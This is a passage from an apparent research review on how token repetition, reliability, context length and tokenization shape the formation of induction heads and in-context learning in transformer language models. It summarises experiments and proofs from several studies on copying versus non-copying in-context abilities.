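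A likelier reason is that the artificial text gave every token the same chance of repeating. In natural text, "urs" may follow "D" almost every time within a chapter about the Dursleys, while the word after "the" keeps changing. An average reliability of 7% can therefore include many pairs that repeat almost every time. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate is a sensible simplification. The formula's failure on CC100 suggests that this simplification loses something important, which artificial sequences with one repetition rate could not have revealed.

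Another experiment used fully artificial languages. Induction heads always formed when repetition was plentiful and each token affected the next. Near the boundary, they formed only in a language with both a Zipfian distribution and groups of tokens that behaved alike, as nouns or verbs do. When the underlying language drew each token independently, no head reached a high attention score, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, though other measures showed some copying in those models. The generated text was also not strictly i.i.d., because the program had forced repeats into it.

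### Whether repetition speeds up learning

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found in *The emergence of sparse attention* that repetition greatly affects when a model learns to concentrate its attention on a few relevant tokens. In their simplest task, only one of the T tokens in a sequence matters. Attention starts out evenly spread, so that token receives 1/T of it and has little influence on the output. If the token appears B times, it receives B/T. The time before learning accelerates is then proportional to T/B, so a token that appears four times shortens this time as much as making the sequence four times shorter.

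They then trained transformers to recall which value was paired with a given key earlier in the input. Repeating the key within the input made this ability appear about four times sooner, and making some keys more common across the whole training set made it appear about twice as soon. The latter changes the marginal distribution of keys, not their clustering. Too much repetition of either kind made models worse on inputs without repeats. For example, when the key appears several times, a model can succeed by choosing the most common value without finding a match.

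The apparent conflict with Aoyama and colleagues arises partly because Zucchet and colleagues recorded when accuracy reached 5%, whereas Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the attention score began to climb. If repetition makes the climb steeper, a model reaches any fixed level sooner even if the climb starts at the same time. Zucchet and colleagues also changed the number of matches per input, which is a stronger intervention than changing how many chunks contain at least one match.

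The effect of window length is harder to reconcile. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer that sees N item-label pairs and has to give the label of one of the items. Before training, the model averages over everything in the input, so the correct label contributes about 1/N of what reaches the output. The signal for learning to match items passes through two such averages and is proportional to 1/N². Muşat and colleagues proved that the time until an induction head forms grows as N², so doubling the number of pairs makes it take about four times as long. Zucchet and colleagues measured a steeper increase in the key-and-value task, to nearly five times as long for twice as many pairs.

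In web text, however, doubling the window reduced the number of updates by a third. The artificial tasks train the model on one answer per sequence, so extra pairs only add distractions. A language model learns from every token, and a longer window contains more predictions and more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits level off while the difficulty of finding a match keeps growing. In one series of runs, induction heads formed later with very long windows, but the researchers caution that the cause is unclear.

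Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness might speed up learning by bringing related items closer together, which would shorten the "effective" context. Their proof gives little support for an effect of distance. It assumes that the matching pair is always the last one before the query, yet the learning time still grows as N². The delay comes from the number of competing items, so in this model burstiness would help by reducing that number.

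### In-context learning without copying

Some in-context abilities may not require repeated tokens. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, studied prompts such as "China Beijing Japan Tokyo France", where the correct next word is "Paris". They proved that an older type of language model, which averages the surrounding words and ignores their order, can complete such prompts if countries and their capitals occur in the same training sentences. The model needs neither attention nor an earlier "France" in the prompt.

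This kind of learning still depends on clustering, but of related words rather than repeats of one word. The model stores the link between France and Paris in its weights, so the prompt only helps to select it.

Wibisono and Wang found that copying a pattern with new tokens has stricter requirements. They trained transformers on sentences of the form "abacdc", in which the first and third tokens of each group match, and tested them on new combinations. The best models were 100% accurate. Inserting one unrelated token at a random place in each training sentence reduced accuracy to zero, but inserting a block of three unrelated tokens that left both groups intact kept it at 100%. Because the number of repeats was the same, the difference in accuracy came from their arrangement.

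Şahin and colleagues tested the distinction between copying and other abilities in natural text by training a billion-parameter model on the Pile. They excluded from its training loss the 31.7% of positions where copying an earlier pair would give the right token. The repeated text stayed in the model's input, so this removed the pressure to copy but kept the clustering.

Only 1 of the 128 heads ever scored above 80% for induction, down from 12. After 5,000 steps, the model continued a repeated random series correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of positions at random hardly changed the ordinary model's result (93.5%).

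The altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 tasks, such as naming capitals or translating words, with five solved examples in the input, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, the altered model did better, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%. On three sentence-level tasks, though, its accuracy fell from 39.2% to 9.4% when examples could share the answer, probably because copying an answer often works there.

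The usual measure of in-context learning can obscure the difference between copying and producing a new answer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of its input. Şahin and colleagues found that an ordinary model's sudden improvement on this measure disappears if one counts only tokens that copying could not predict. Repeated pairs therefore seem necessary for strong copying, but much less so for tasks that require a new answer.

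### Small models and short runs

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with up to 350 million parameters. They used larger models, trained by others, only to check when induction heads appear. Their results on repetition and reliability come from small models and may not hold for large ones.

A billion tokens is also very little training. In the Omniglot experiments, in-context learning sometimes faded after long training, and the billion-token runs were too short to show whether this also happens with text. In the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained on 41.7 billion tokens, many heads reached a high induction score early and then declined, so a head's strength after a billion tokens may not reliably predict its strength later. Şahin and colleagues repeated their comparison with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and found similar trends, but both models still did poorly on some tasks,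 such as translating from Polish.

Tokenization also affects how often pairs repeat. Splitting a rare name into three pieces creates two pairs that recur whenever the name does. In most of the collections that Aoyama and colleagues measured, tokenizers with smaller vocabularies, which split more words, produced more repeated tokens. Some of the repetition that induction heads use therefore comes from the tokenizer, and a model trained on whole words might need longer windows to get as much repetition.
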